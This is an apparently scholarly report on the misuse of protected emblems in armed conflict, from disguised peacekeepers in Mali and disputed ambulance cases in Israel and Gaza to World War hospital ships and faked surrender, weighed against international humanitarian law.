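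The Defense Post's *Mali militants disguised as peacekeepers attack French and UN bases* gives differing accounts from Mali's security ministry and the French army. The ministry said that men wearing the blue helmets of UN peacekeepers were in two cars full of explosives, one in Malian army colours and the other marked "UN". It said that the first car exploded and the defenders stopped the second. The French army said that three vehicle bombs exploded and that the attackers meant to use them to breach the camp's perimeter. Its spokesman said that some attackers got inside, "including some disguised as peacekeepers".

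The two governments therefore agree on the disguises but disagree about how many vehicles there were and whether all of them exploded. Mars Attaque (2019), a commentator's blog, also counts three vehicles. It says the attackers had captured them in an earlier raid on a Malian base and repainted some of them. *15 militants killed in Timbuktu attack says France*, an agency report carried by the Gulf Times, says the attackers dressed as peacekeepers to confuse the troops trying to repel the assault. If that was the aim, it had limited success, since the French spokesman said that the defenders had not fired on each other.

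The attack killed one peacekeeper, from Burkina Faso. It injured seven peacekeepers, seven French soldiers and two Malian civilians, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Condemns Attack in Mali on Mission Peacekeepers, France Forces*. Mali had at first reported about a dozen wounded in each force. France said about 15 attackers were killed.

The Secretary-General's statement called this the largest attack on MINUSMA since its deployment and warned that attacks on peacekeepers may be war crimes. It did not mention the false markings or the blue helmets. His quarterly report, the United Nations' *Situation in Mali* (2018), attributed the attack to the Group for the Support of Islam and Muslims, a jihadist alliance known as JNIM, and said it showed an ability to carry out "increasingly complex operations". United Nations (2018), a report to the Security Council by a panel of experts,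 cites a JNIM communiqué of 20 April claiming responsibility. That claim establishes who attacked the camp, but the evidence for the disguise comes from Mali and France. Both were at war with JNIM, though they reported the disguise separately and in detail.

Painting "UN" on a car without the organisation's permission is enough to break Article 38(2) of Additional Protocol I. Additional Protocol II, which covers internal wars like Mali's, has no matching article, but according to the ICRC's study of customary law, the ban applies in those wars too. On that basis, the men who marked the car at Timbuktu had already broken the law by marking it, before they reached the camp.

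It is harder to say whether they also committed perfidy. The red cross always signals legal protection, but the UN emblem does so only while peacekeepers are entitled to be treated as civilians. If a UN force becomes a party to the fighting, its soldiers are lawful targets, and falsely wearing a blue helmet is then similar to wearing an enemy uniform. A guard at a UN camp may also let a white vehicle approach because he thinks it belongs to his own side, as he might with the car in Malian army colours. He is then mistaken about who is in the car, but he need not have any belief about their legal protection. The witness in Mogadishu, by contrast, seems to have taken the bombers for foreign civilians.

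Moreover, nobody has shown that the disguise put the peacekeeper's killer in a position to shoot him. MINUSMA announced that he died in an exchange of gunfire. The Timbuktu attack can reasonably be called perfidy, but the case is weaker than at Kandahar, where the deception depended on an ambulance's protected status.

### Accusations between Israel and the Palestinians

Israel has long accused Palestinian armed groups of misusing ambulances. In March 2002 it said that soldiers at a checkpoint near Ramallah had found an explosive belt in a Palestine Red Crescent ambulance, under a stretcher carrying a sick child. They arrested the driver. This allegation is more substantial than most because it involves a physical object, a known vehicle and an identified suspect. But Israel held all three, so outsiders had to rely largely on its account. If that account is right, the driver was smuggling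 a weapon under the emblem, which would be a serious misuse but not perfidy, because the belt hurt nobody.

In October 2004, the Israeli army published drone footage from Gaza that it said showed men loading a rocket into a UN ambulance. UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, replied that the long object was a folded stretcher, and the army withdrew the claim. Trained analysts with the original footage had made the accusation, which is a reason for caution about later claims based on aerial images alone.

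Since October 2023, Israel and Hamas have repeatedly contradicted each other about the use of ambulances. On 3 November 2023, Israel struck an ambulance outside al-Shifa hospital in Gaza City and said a Hamas cell had been using it. The Palestine Red Crescent said the ambulance was part of a convoy evacuating the wounded and that the strike killed 15 people. Hamas denied that its fighters were on board. Human Rights Watch investigated and found no evidence that the ambulance was being used for a military purpose. This does not rule out that a fighter was inside, but Israel published no evidence with its claim, and a wounded fighter would have been entitled to travel in the ambulance.

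In March 2025 Israeli troops near Rafah killed 15 rescue workers, most of whom had been travelling in ambulances and a fire engine. The army first said that the vehicles had approached without headlights or emergency signals. A video from a dead medic's phone showed marked vehicles with their lights on, and the army admitted that its first account was mistaken. It still said that six of the dead belonged to Hamas, which the Red Crescent denied. Hamas membership alone would not show that the ambulances were carrying weapons or healthy fighters.

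Israeli forces have misused medical signs as well. In December 2024, security cameras in the Balata refugee camp in Nablus filmed Israeli soldiers getting out of a vehicle marked as an ambulance during a raid. The footage makes this case better documented than most accusations on either side. Eleven months earlier, other Israeli soldiers had entered a hospital in Jenin disguised as medical staff and civilians.

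This record suggests that both sides have probably used ambulances for military purposes at some time, but it does not justify treating Palestinian ambulances in general as military vehicles.

### How common is misuse?

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often ambulances and UN-marked vehicles have carried fighters or bombs. Organisations that collect data on violence against health care mainly study attacks on medical workers and vehicles, and seldom count misuse separately. The ICRC's *Health Care in Danger* (2011), a conference report, draws on the organisation's study of sixteen countries. It says one of the main causes of damage to hospitals and other facilities is armed groups entering them to intimidate staff, steal supplies, occupy the premises or "commandeer vehicles for medical or tactical purposes".

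That category shows that armed groups do take medical vehicles, but not how often they misuse them. It records the seizure and not what happened afterwards, so it counts a group that seizes an ambulance to fetch its wounded the same way as one that seizes it to move gunmen or plant a bomb. The World Health Organization's surveillance system for attacks on health care has a similar limitation. Its category for the militarisation of health assets includes both a clinic that soldiers turn into a barracks and an ambulance full of rifles.

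UN reporting from Mali gave little detail on disguise. The Secretary-General's report for the period that included the Timbuktu attack counted 44 attacks by armed groups, sorted by target and region. It also recorded 93 incidents with improvised explosive devices in 2018 up to 18 May, compared with 55 a year earlier. Neither figure separates attackers who used protected signs from those who did not. Aid organisations suffered 50 security incidents, up from 41 in the previous period, and most were break-ins and vehicle thefts. Vehicle theft makes disguised attacks easier because a group that steals a marked vehicle, as al-Shabaab apparently did, does not need to forge the markings.

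Even a careful count of known cases would be misleading. Bombs in ambulances make international news, but the count would miss rifles smuggled successfully by ambulance because they leave no record. False or mistaken accusations would inflate it. Calculating a rate would also require the number of ordinary ambulance journeys in the same places, which the published figures do not include.

The five bombings in Afghanistan, Somalia and Mali killed at least 125 people between 2009 and 2018, about three-quarters of them in Kabul. A single misuse can kill many people, so a guard who waves through every ambulance is taking a real risk. But five attacks are almost no basis for estimating the chance that the next ambulance at his checkpoint contains a bomb. An ordinary patient is more likely to be harmed by the guard's response than by a bomb, since a search can delay treatment long enough to kill.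 After the Kandahar attack, De Maio similarly warned that such bombings undermine access to health care, which was already precarious for many Afghans.

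## What does it cost to check whether an ambulance is genuine?

Checking an ambulance delays the patient. Published average delays for Palestinian ambulances range from about 15 minutes at checkpoints to 68 minutes at the crossing from Gaza into Israel. The number of patients who die because of such delays is much less certain. The law lets soldiers stop and search an ambulance, but not shoot at it because they suspect it. The bombings in Kandahar and Kabul show why soldiers want to search ambulances.

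### What the law allows at a checkpoint

Gillard's *Addressing the crisis of medical care in armed conflict* (2026), a legal study for the London policy institute Chatham House, explains that soldiers may search medical vehicles or make them take a particular route. They may not interfere with an ambulance's work deliberately and without good reason, and they must take account of the patient's need to reach a hospital quickly. The treaties set no specific time limit. For guidance, Gillard turns to the rules on relief convoys, which require "rapid and unimpeded passage" but allow searches. She also recommends that armies avoid searching the same vehicle several times on one journey. That would help on roads where soldiers examine vehicles and cargo at one checkpoint after another, as Rao and Breitegger (2025) describe in *Reaffirming the obligation to protect medical facilities and support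 their functioning*.

Turning an ambulance back is a more serious step than searching it. The ICRC's *Promoting Military Operational Practice That Ensures Safe Access* (2014), which draws on confidential talks with armed forces from 29 countries, advises armies to refuse passage only for "imperative military necessity" and to specify in advance who may make that decision.

If soldiers find that an armed group is moving weapons under a patient's stretcher, the ambulance is being misused, but it keeps its special protection until the soldiers have given a warning and the people responsible have ignored it. Gillard says an ambulance carrying both wounded people and weapons should be allowed to finish its journey if it poses no immediate threat. Where possible, soldiers should remove the weapons and spare the vehicle. If someone is attacking from the ambulance, the warning goes to the people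 on board and may give them only moments to stop. Some military manuals require no warning when troops are returning fire.

Even after a warning is ignored, an ambulance may be attacked only if its use makes it a military objective and the expected harm to patients and crew is not excessive. In practice, armies seem to skip the warning. Gillard looked for recent examples and found no report of a warning before the attacks on medical facilities in Ukraine, Sudan, Yemen or Myanmar.

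### What each step of an inspection can reveal

The treaties assume that a government or armed group controls the ambulances it assigns to medical work. If this control worked, soldiers could check whether a vehicle was authorised. Gillard could not find an example of an authority exercising it during a war, so soldiers usually have to judge the vehicle for themselves.

A soldier at a checkpoint may have been told to expect the ambulance. The ICRC advises armies to set up clear procedures for receiving number plates, crew identities and routes before planned journeys. Advance notice shows that a real service expected to send that vehicle, though in an emergency there is little time to give it. Markings and plates add little by themselves, because a stolen ambulance has genuine ones. Identity cards can confirm that the crew work for the service, but not that they are free from threats. The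 soldier can also ask where the patient is going, and someone can check the answer by telephone. The Kabul bomber of 2018 passed his first checkpoint by naming a nearby hospital.

A real patient does not prove that an ambulance is harmless. In the March 2002 West Bank case, Israel said that the explosive belt lay under a stretcher carrying a sick child. Soldiers are likely to find a belt or a rifle only if they search under the stretcher and inside the compartments, but searching puts them next to any bomb. The Kabul bomber detonated his when police stopped him. A search therefore protects people beyond the checkpoint better than it protects the soldiers who carry it out.

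At the entrances to Jerusalem, most patients arriving from the West Bank change ambulances. In a "back-to-back" transfer, the crew of an ambulance with West Bank plates carries the patient by stretcher to a waiting ambulance with Jerusalem plates. *Ambulance, how is the rescue network organized in Palestine?*, an undated article on the emergency-services site Emergency Live, reports that the Palestine Red Crescent uses this procedure for 93% of its transfers from the West Bank to East Jerusalem. Anything hidden in the first ambulance stays behind, so soldiers need to check only the patient, the stretcher and any companions. The transfer takes at least ten minutes, in the open air, and security checks often make it longer. It also ties up a second ambulance and crew.

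How much a ten-minute delay matters depends on the patient. Ambulance workers told MAP (Medical Aid for Palestinians, a British charity) that the people they collect from Gaza are overwhelmingly medical transfers, such as cancer patients going to Jerusalem for radiotherapy, while trauma cases come mainly from Jerusalem itself. A cancer patient, unlike someone who is bleeding, can often travel at an agreed hour. The ICRC suggests scheduling routine journeys, such as those for dialysis, outside the busiest times and giving medical vehicles a separate lane or a place at the front of the queue, both of which shorten the wait without weakening the search.

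### How long ambulances wait, and who dies

The longest reported average wait for ambulances is 68 minutes at Erez, the crossing between Gaza and Israel, according to a World Health Organization (WHO) report on 2019 to 2021, cited in an agency story in Daily Sabah (2023). Erez was a heavily controlled border post, so the figure is a poor guide to waits at roadside checkpoints. The same WHO report found that Israel approved 65% of Gaza patients' applications to leave. Many refusals therefore happen before any ambulance sets out, and a count of vehicles turned back would miss them.

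Al Jazeera's *The Paramedics of Jerusalem* cites Red Crescent data showing an average delay of 15 minutes at checkpoints in general. The piece gives eight minutes as the recommended response time for urgent calls in most places, so the average delay alone is nearly twice that. The Red Crescent has the best access to its own journey records, but it also campaigns against the delays. Neither its average nor WHO's separates the search from the queue or the wait for permission, so we can't tell from either how much time soldiers would save by searching less thoroughly.

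Deaths are harder to count. The ICRC reports that wounded people have died while waiting for an ambulance or on the way to hospital, and that women have given birth at checkpoints without proper medical help, but it gives no totals. In the mid-2000s, UN human rights officials passed on Palestinian health ministry figures showing that more than 60 women had given birth at checkpoints since 2000 and that more than 30 of the babies had died. One party to the conflict compiled those figures, and they cannot show how many of the babies would have survived in a hospital, though a death rate of around half suggests that the delays killed some of them.

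Checks can delay even an arranged mission by a well-known organisation for hours. On 9 December 2023 a WHO team and the Red Crescent set out to deliver supplies to a hospital in northern Gaza and bring back critically ill patients. WHO (2023) complained of delays and detentions at a military checkpoint and said a patient had reportedly died during the mission. Common Dreams, an American news site, adds that soldiers held two Red Crescent workers for more than an hour, then stopped the convoy again at the same checkpoint on its way back with the wounded. The reported death followed the delay, but the delay may not have caused it.

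WHO's regular monitoring counts attacks on health care but does not measure the time patients lost. WHO (2024) recorded 480 attacks in the West Bank between 7 October 2023 and 28 May 2024.

In Ethiopia's Amhara region, where the army is fighting the Fano militia, suspicion has kept ambulances from setting out. A doctor told Human Rights Watch, in testimony quoted by Gillard, that his hospital's ambulance was essentially "non-operational" because the drivers feared that the army would accuse them of carrying Fano fighters and that Fano would accuse them of carrying soldiers. This evidence comes from a few health workers and includes no measured times, but it suggests that average delays understate the problem because they leave out journeys that nobody makes. The problem extends beyond these two conflicts. In ICRC data from its 16-country study and 22 field delegations, delay and refusal at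 checkpoints were among the main forms of interference with medical vehicles.

### The Israeli case for inspection

Israel argues that armed groups have used both ambulances and patients. Besides the belt of 2002, it points to a woman caught by soldiers at Erez in June 2005, who was wearing explosives and carrying a permit for treatment in an Israeli hospital. Her permit was genuine, which explains why soldiers search patients as well as vehicles. The Israeli military also says that Hamas regularly operates from medical facilities. The ICRC accepts part of this reasoning. It says that checkpoints are usually lawful and that the soldiers guarding them are often particularly vulnerable.

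In April 2002, during heavy fighting in the West Bank, Israel's Supreme Court ruled on a petition by Physicians for Human Rights. It accepted that the army had to act against the abuse of ambulances and hospitals, but held that this did not justify sweeping breaches of humanitarian rules. In May 2004, in a case about an operation in Rafah, it held that the army must do everything the fighting allows to let wounded residents be evacuated. These rulings support searching an ambulance on security grounds and rule out treating all ambulances as hostile. They set no limit on how long a search may take.

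### The killings near Rafah

Before dawn on 23 March 2025, Israeli soldiers near Rafah in southern Gaza shot dead eight Red Crescent workers, six members of the Civil Defence rescue service and a UN employee. The soldiers had not first stopped or searched the victims' vehicles. The army initially said the vehicles had no lights on, but withdrew the claim after a video filmed by one of the dead medics disproved it. Gazeta's *'Foram atacados um por um e enterrados em vala comum'*, a Brazilian newspaper report, adds that the army at first counted nine militants among the dead and later alleged six.

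Fabian (2025), in *Admitting ‘errors,’ IDF fires officer over killing of 15 rescue workers*, gives the timeline from the army's inquiry. At 3:57 a.m., soldiers lying in ambush took an ambulance for a Hamas police car and fired on it, killing two people. They questioned a third man as a suspected Hamas member and released him in the morning. During the next hour they let several vehicles pass, including an ambulance and a fire truck, and detained a father and son on foot without shooting.

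Shortly after 5 a.m., drone operators warned of a suspicious convoy, which they could not identify as ambulances. It stopped about 20 metres from some of the soldiers, and rescue workers ran out, apparently to help the people in the first ambulance. The officer in command thought Hamas was attacking and opened fire. His men charged, shooting for about three minutes, and realised when they reached the vehicles that the people were unarmed. At 5:18 they fired on a pickup truck that they had recognised as a UN vehicle and killed the UN employee. The inquiry found that this last shooting broke protocol and that the officer had reported the night's events inaccurately. The army dismissed him.

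Accounts of the inquiry differ on what the officer saw. Fabian writes that the officer could see only the fire engine, which he took for an ordinary truck. CBS News reports that the inquiry found he judged the ambulances to be Hamas's "due to poor night visibility". If Fabian is right, the officer never saw the ambulances' markings. On CBS's account, he may have seen ambulances and believed that Hamas was using them. The soldiers did recognise the UN truck, but fired on it anyway.

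The Red Crescent called the army's inquiry "full of lies", and in February 2026 two research groups, Forensic Architecture and Earshot, challenged it on visibility with an analysis of recordings from the scene. According to NDTV's *910 Bullets, 15 Deaths*, they counted at least 910 shots and placed the soldiers on a raised sandbank 38 to 48 metres away, where they would have clearly seen the markings and lights. They also concluded that the soldiers fired continuously on the aid workers for over two hours. Felesteen's *مجزرة المسعفين في رفح*, a Palestinian newspaper report written in openly partisan language, says the groups found at least eight shots from very close range and concluded that soldiers had executed some of the workers. The army's inquiry had found no evidence of executions.

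Muller (2026) reports in *Israeli military to open criminal probes into 2 Gaza attacks* that the military ordered a criminal investigation on 19 August 2026 because the shooting raised "a reasonable suspicion of criminal misconduct". This falls short of a finding of guilt, but it goes well beyond the "operational misunderstanding" that the army described in April 2025, according to DW's account of the inquiry. Poor visibility would not settle the legal question in the soldiers' favour, since the law requires all feasible precautions to confirm that a target is legitimate. The soldiers had shown with the father and son that they could detain people without firing.

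The military also opened a criminal investigation into the case of an ambulance that had waited for clearance. In January 2024 the Red Crescent spent hours seeking the military's permission to reach Hind Rajab, a five-year-old girl trapped in a car in Gaza City. A shell allegedly hit the ambulance as it arrived, and searchers later found the girl and two paramedics dead. The military cited "alleged failures in the coordination" of the ambulance's movement. Coordination, which should have made a check on the road unnecessary, took hours and did not protect the crew.

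### Does misuse make soldiers distrust real ambulances?

Gillard thinks that repeatedly using an institution's vehicles to carry weapons or healthy fighters is "likely to undermine trust in all the fleet" and lead to more searches. That is a sensible prediction, and Israel cites past misuse as a reason for its inspections. The ICRC also lists misuse as a cause of trouble at checkpoints, but it lists seven other causes too, including vague orders, inexperienced soldiers, poor communication, slow decisions, curfews and revenge for attacks on an army's own medical vehicles. Ambulances can therefore face serious delays even in a war where nobody has misused one.

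The evidence for a link between misuse and shooting is weaker. The Rafah inquiry attributed the soldiers' fear to their belief that they had already met Hamas that night, and that belief came from their mistake about the first ambulance. The inquiry's published findings include no earlier case of an ambulance carrying fighters. The soldiers may still have had stories of such cases in mind, particularly if the officer did recognise the ambulances. But the army points out that the soldiers let other ambulances pass, which counts against a general distrust of the emblem.

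The drivers in Amhara show that accusations can cause harm without any proven misuse. Attacks on medics can also make the emblem less useful. Gillard describes how Danish forces in Afghanistan advised their medical staff not to display it after the Taliban had repeatedly attacked medical vehicles and personnel. The Danes feared that the emblem would draw fire and were not worried about false ambulances.

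To measure the effect of misuse, researchers would need waiting times for ambulances and ordinary cars at the same checkpoints before and after a known case of misuse. They would need the times for cars because soldiers take longer to check everyone after a bombing. The averages from Erez and the Red Crescent cannot be used for this comparison, since each combines months or years of journeys and covers only ambulances.

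## Did hospital ships carry troops and munitions in the World Wars?

At least one did. In August 1945 American sailors found about 1,500 Japanese soldiers and some 30 tons of ammunition aboard the hospital ship Tachibana Maru. In 1917 Germany accused Allied hospital ships of carrying troops and munitions, and its submarines attacked several. But a German court later found no truth in the accusation against the Llandovery Castle, whose sinking killed 234 people. The evidence against the Tachibana Maru, the best-documented case, is stronger than any available on land because a navy can search a ship for days, much longer than soldiers can hold an ambulance at a checkpoint.

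### How an enemy recognises a hospital ship

At the battle of Lissa in the Adriatic in 1866, an Italian warship was rammed and sank, and hundreds of sailors drowned because no ship could rescue them. *The Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (Pictet, Mouton et al., 1960) describes how such losses led states to draft protections for medical ships. Hague Convention X of 1907 set the rules that applied in both World Wars.

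Before using a military hospital ship, a government had to tell the enemy the ship's name. It had to paint the ship white with a green band and fly the red cross flag beside the national one. *British Prize Court The Ophelia* (1916) quotes the rule that the enemy could not capture such ships, and the undertaking governments gave in return "not to use these ships for any military purpose". Enemy warships could stop and search the ships to check that governments complied.

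An enemy captain could check a white ship's name against the list of hospital ships he had received, but he had to search the ship to learn what was in its hold.

### The Ophelia and the charge of scouting

Britain accused the German hospital ship Ophelia of scouting for the German fleet. Nobody claimed that it carried troops or munitions. HMS Meteor stopped the Ophelia in the North Sea on 18 October 1914 and took it to Yarmouth, apparently without loss of life. The case went to a prize court, a national court that decides whether a navy has lawfully captured a ship.

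*The German Hospital Ship Ophelia*, a newspaper report of the hearing, sets out both sides' evidence. The Crown accepted that Germany had completed all the formalities. Its case began with a British submarine commander who had watched the ship on 8 October. He said it hoisted a large red cross flag on seeing him, then fled at speed, although according to its log it was looking for a sunken torpedo boat. When the Meteor's boarding officer asked about the voyage of 18 October, the surgeon in command said he had orders to go to a certain position and look around, but did not know what for. According to the New Zealand newspaper Dominion (1915), he told the court he supposed he was to look for dead bodies.

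The boarding officer searched the ship and found nothing suspicious. However, a British telegraphist had heard a coded signal nearby that day, and the ship's wireless log contained only press reports. The crew had thrown their codes overboard. An inspector later found more than a thousand coloured signal lights, far more than a hospital ship normally carried. He also judged the ship unsuitable for patients because it was poorly ventilated and the crew would have to hoist the sick into the wards by derrick. His opinion on the wards is useful because he thought at the time that Britain wanted to buy the ship for use as a hospital ship.

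Germany's lawyer answered most of this, arguing that the Ophelia did not need to be a floating hospital because it was meant to carry patients to a base. It needed wireless, which the 1907 convention expressly allowed hospital ships to have, to receive calls for help. It needed a code because an open message could reveal where warships were, and the crew had destroyed the codes under orders, to keep information about minefields from the enemy. There had also been real disasters to attend to. A British submarine had sunk a German torpedo boat on 6 October, and British warships had sunk four more on 17 October.

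On 21 May 1915 the court upheld the seizure. According to Historical RFA's *Requisitioned Auxiliary*, a history of the ship's later British service, the court found that Germany had used the Ophelia for military purposes and had not built, adapted or used it as a hospital ship. The Privy Council upheld the decision in 1916. The Crown never decoded the signal or produced a scouting report from the ship, so the case for espionage was circumstantial, and both courts belonged to the country that had captured it. The destroyed codes and missing wireless records still gave reason to doubt the German account.

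### Germany's accusation against Allied hospital ships

At the end of January 1917, Germany accused Britain and France of using hospital ships to move troops and munitions. It said it would no longer tolerate their hospital ships in the English Channel and the southern North Sea, and soon extended the threat to the Mediterranean. The German admiral Reinhard Scheer later cited the seizure of the Ophelia as part of the justification.

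Britain denied the charge. The ICRC protested that Germany could have searched the ships, as the 1907 convention allowed, instead of torpedoing them. The objection was legally sound, but searching was dangerous for a submarine. It had to surface, stop, and send part of its small crew to another ship, in waters that enemy warships patrolled.

In May 1917 a German submarine sank the British hospital ship Dover Castle in the Mediterranean, killing at least six people. The German supreme court in Leipzig tried the submarine's commander, Karl Neumann, in 1921 and acquitted him because he had followed orders he was entitled to believe were lawful reprisals. The acquittal did not establish that the Dover Castle or any other hospital ship had carried troops.

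### Spanish officers on board

In August 1917 Spain brokered a way to check hospital ships' cargo without searching them at sea. *The Pirate War*, a news report from Madrid, says that Germany agreed to give the ships safe conduct if Spanish naval officers on board guaranteed that they carried only the sick and wounded. The British minister Lord Robert Cecil confirmed the arrangement to Parliament, but the Auckland Star's *Hospital Ships* (1917) reports that he was still waiting for Germany's definite assurance. By 10 September King Alfonso had obtained the belligerents' agreement. According to the North Otago Times' *On the Seas* (1917), it covered British and French hospital ships in the Mediterranean and in the Atlantic as far north as the English Channel.

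The arrangement suited submarine warfare because a German captain needed only to trust a Spanish officer, whose neutral government had little reason to lie for either side, instead of boarding the ship or believing a British denial. An officer who travelled with the ship could also watch it between ports, whereas a search would show only what was on board at the time.

The scheme also gave Britain a reason to police the use of the red cross on other ships. In November 1917 the American steamer Kiowa, painted white and marked with red crosses, reached Gibraltar with food and medical stores for Serbian prisoners of war. Sims (1917), the American admiral commanding in European waters, approved a message reporting that the British Admiralty wanted to paint the ship grey, remove its markings and send it on in a convoy. The Admiralty feared that a ship of "uncertain character" would compromise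 the agreement with Germany. The Kiowa's cargo was humanitarian, but no Spanish officer had vouched for it under the scheme.

Spanish officers were still travelling with ships homeward bound from Gibraltar in June 1918, according to a member of Parliament quoted in Hansard (1918), the record of British parliamentary debates. In the same exchange, a navy minister said Britain had received no notice that Germany intended to sink hospital ships that kept west of a line from Land's End to Ushant, an island off Brittany.

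That year German submarines sank three British hospital ships, all north of the waters covered by the Spanish agreement. They sank the Rewa in January, killing four people, and the Glenart Castle in February, killing 162, both in the Bristol Channel. The third was the Llandovery Castle. The locations fit the view that the observers protected ships where both sides had accepted them, but three sinkings are too few to prove it. The agreement also did not cover the seas around Britain, where the danger was greatest.

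### The sinking of the Llandovery Castle

On 27 June 1918, eight days after the minister's statement, the German submarine U-86 torpedoed the Llandovery Castle off southern Ireland, far west of the line he had named. The ship was returning to England from Halifax, Canada, where it had taken wounded soldiers. The submarine's commander, Helmut Patzig, questioned survivors and accused them of carrying American airmen. They said the ship carried only its crew and Canadian medical staff. The submarine then fired on the lifeboats. Only 24 of the 258 people on board survived, all in one boat, and the dead included all 14 nurses.

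Patzig had left Germany by the time the Leipzig court took up the case in July 1921, so it tried two of his officers, Ludwig Dithmar and John Boldt. The judges found that the ship had carried no airmen, other combatants or munitions, and that Patzig had exceeded his orders, since the German navy had authorised attacks on hospital ships only inside its declared zones. Obedience to Patzig was no defence, because anyone would have known that an order to fire on lifeboats was unlawful. The court convicted both officers of helping to kill the people in the lifeboats and sentenced them to four years in prison, but both escaped within months.

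These findings are unusually strong because a German court made them against German officers, soon after a war in which their government had accused Allied hospital ships of carrying troops. They clear only the Llandovery Castle of that accusation. Patzig could have stopped and searched the ship to test his suspicion, but he asked about the airmen only after torpedoing it.

### What the Americans found on the Tachibana Maru

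The Americans searched the Japanese hospital ship Tachibana Maru and found troops and munitions aboard. American policy was to leave enemy hospital ships alone unless there was prima facie evidence of a flagrant violation, according to the Department of State's *Memorandum by the Special War Problems Division* (1945). The department thought Japan was unlikely to interfere with Allied hospital ships except in retaliation, which gave the United States a practical reason for restraint.

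The U.S. Navy's *Action Report* (1945), by the captain of the destroyer Charrette, describes the search. Two destroyers collected marines, interpreters, barbed wire and hand grenades, then followed the ship overnight through the Banda Sea, north of Timor. At 6:37 a.m. on 3 August, the Charrette's crew ordered it to stop and saw people throwing what looked like weighted bags overboard. A search party boarded at 6:58 and at 7:50 found mortar shells in boxes marked with red crosses and labelled as medical supplies. The ship's medical officer later called the boarding a routine check, but the preparations suggest the navy already suspected the ship.

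The U.S. Navy's *Report on Japanese Hospital Ship TACHIBANA MARU* (1945), written by the medical officer, shows how easily a brief inspection could have missed the cargo. He opened several large boxes marked as medical supplies and found thousands of ampoules of vitamins. The men in the wards lay with their eyes closed. A Japanese roster listed diagnoses for 1,538 patients, including 550 with beriberi, a disease of vitamin deficiency, and 400 with malaria. But the ship had only three doctors and no operating room, and every "patient" could walk to the toilet unaided. When the ship reached port, the men marched off and formed ranks, and he concluded that "troops" was a more accurate word for them than "patients".

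The full search, at the island of Morotai, turned up about 400 rifles, 15 light machine guns, 45 small mortars, and shells and equipment for field howitzers. The men had been sleeping on weapons and ammunition. The Americans found some of the machine guns only on the fourth day, after clearing nearly everything out of one compartment.

Reports differ on how many men were on board and how ill they were. *Drama of Fake Hospital Ship Capture* (Vesey, 1945) counts 1,663 soldiers and says most could have fought immediately. That total probably includes the crew, because the prisoners and internees the navy later transferred add up to the same number. *Bogus Hospital Ship*, an Associated Press report, gives 1,562 patients and cites a medical officer's estimate that three-quarters could return to combat after a short rest. *Red Cross Abused* (Otago Daily Times, 1945) says the boarding party removed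 some men's bandages and found no wounds underneath.

George Koshi, a lawyer who defended some of the accused at the later war crimes trial, remembered the passengers as a complete regiment, but also as sick and half starved. In *George Koshi Interview* (1997), he recalled that the ship's captain was sentenced to about seven years and others to between three and seven. He first said that the court had convicted everyone, then that it had acquitted some, so his memory of the verdicts, half a century later, is unreliable.

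The passengers' health made little difference to whether Japan had broken the rules, because a hospital ship carrying sick soldiers still could not carry artillery shells disguised as medicine. The navy's report mentions no deaths in the seizure, and under today's law this would be improper use of the emblem but not perfidy.

### The rumours about the Centaur

The Japanese submarine I-177 torpedoed the Australian hospital ship Centaur off Queensland on 14 May 1943 and killed 268 of the 332 people on board. Australia had notified Japan of the ship's status, and it displayed red crosses and the identification number 47.

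Suspicion about the cargo had begun in Sydney before the ship sailed. The ship was taking an army medical unit, the 2/12th Field Ambulance, to New Guinea, and the unit's drivers arrived with rifles and ammunition. Its master objected, and dock workers feared he was being asked to carry commandos or military supplies. He let the rifles aboard after officials assured him that the 1907 convention allowed medical personnel to carry arms. Dock workers searched the rest of the cargo for weapons.

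After the sinking, these events fed rumours that the Centaur had been carrying troops or munitions, but no evidence has confirmed them. The uniformed men were medical personnel and their drivers, and the rifles were a small, declared exception, unlike the hidden arsenal on the Tachibana Maru. The submarine's crew never searched the Centaur, and no court tried the submarine's commander, Hajime Nakagawa, for the attack, so his reasons remain unknown. He may have believed the ship was carrying soldiers, attacked it knowing it was a hospital ship, or failed to recognise it.

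### Search and observers under the 1949 convention

The Second Geneva Convention of 1949 replaced the 1907 rules and settled several of these disputes. A government must now notify the enemy at least ten days before it uses a hospital ship and give the ship's tonnage, length and number of masts and funnels. All outside surfaces must be white, with large dark red crosses on the hull and decks, visible from the sea and air.

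Article 31 lets the enemy search the ship, order it away, set its course and control its wireless. In serious circumstances, the enemy may also detain it for up to seven days after stopping it. A search like the one at Morotai would barely fit within that limit, since the Tachibana Maru took three days to reach port and searchers did not find some of its machine guns until their fourth day of searching.

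The same article lets the enemy temporarily place a commissioner on the ship to check that it follows the enemy's orders, as the 1907 convention already allowed. Either side may also put neutral observers on its own ships, by agreement or on its own initiative, to verify that the ships obey the convention. This makes the Spanish arrangement a standing option. A falsely accused government can invite observers without the enemy's consent, although they will protect the ship only if the enemy knows about them and believes them.

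The convention also bans secret codes on hospital ships, which removes the ambiguity that complicated the Ophelia case. It allows them to carry extra medical personnel, as the Centaur did. The rules on weapons taken from the wounded, and on warning a misused ship before attacking it, are much the same as on land. Naval officers can now also identify a hospital ship by radio and acoustic means, but these, like white paint, don't show what is in the hold.

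## What happens when surrender is faked?

Soldiers who pretend to surrender, then kill the enemy who comes to take them prisoner, commit perfidy. This is hard to prove, because one man often gives up while another nearby fights on, which can look like a trick to the soldiers facing them. The evidence from Goose Green in 1982, Nasiriyah in 2003 and Makiivka in 2022 does not rule out such confusion. Fear of such tricks is also dangerous. In December 2023 Israeli soldiers in Gaza killed three Israeli hostages, one of them waving a white flag, after the army had for days dismissed their calls for help as bait.

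### What counts as surrender

Article 41 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacking a soldier who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", as long as he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. It does not specify how he must express it. Buchan's *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law* (2018) derives a three-part test from military manuals and other state practice. The soldier must do something that clearly shows he has stopped fighting, the enemy must reasonably be able to notice it in the circumstances, and the soldier must submit unconditionally to his captor.

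Military manuals widely accept laying down weapons and raising hands as a sign of surrender. Retreating does not count as surrender, because retreating troops can regroup and attack again. An attacker does not normally have to offer the enemy a chance to surrender before opening fire.

The second part of the test protects soldiers who honestly miss a signal. In the 1991 Gulf War, American tanks fitted with ploughs filled in Iraqi trenches and buried soldiers who had tried to surrender. The Pentagon argued that soldiers cannot easily offer or receive a surrender in the middle of a hard fight. Buchan accepts reasonableness as the standard, but thinks it may require a commander who has pinned down the enemy to look through binoculars or night-vision goggles before attacking.

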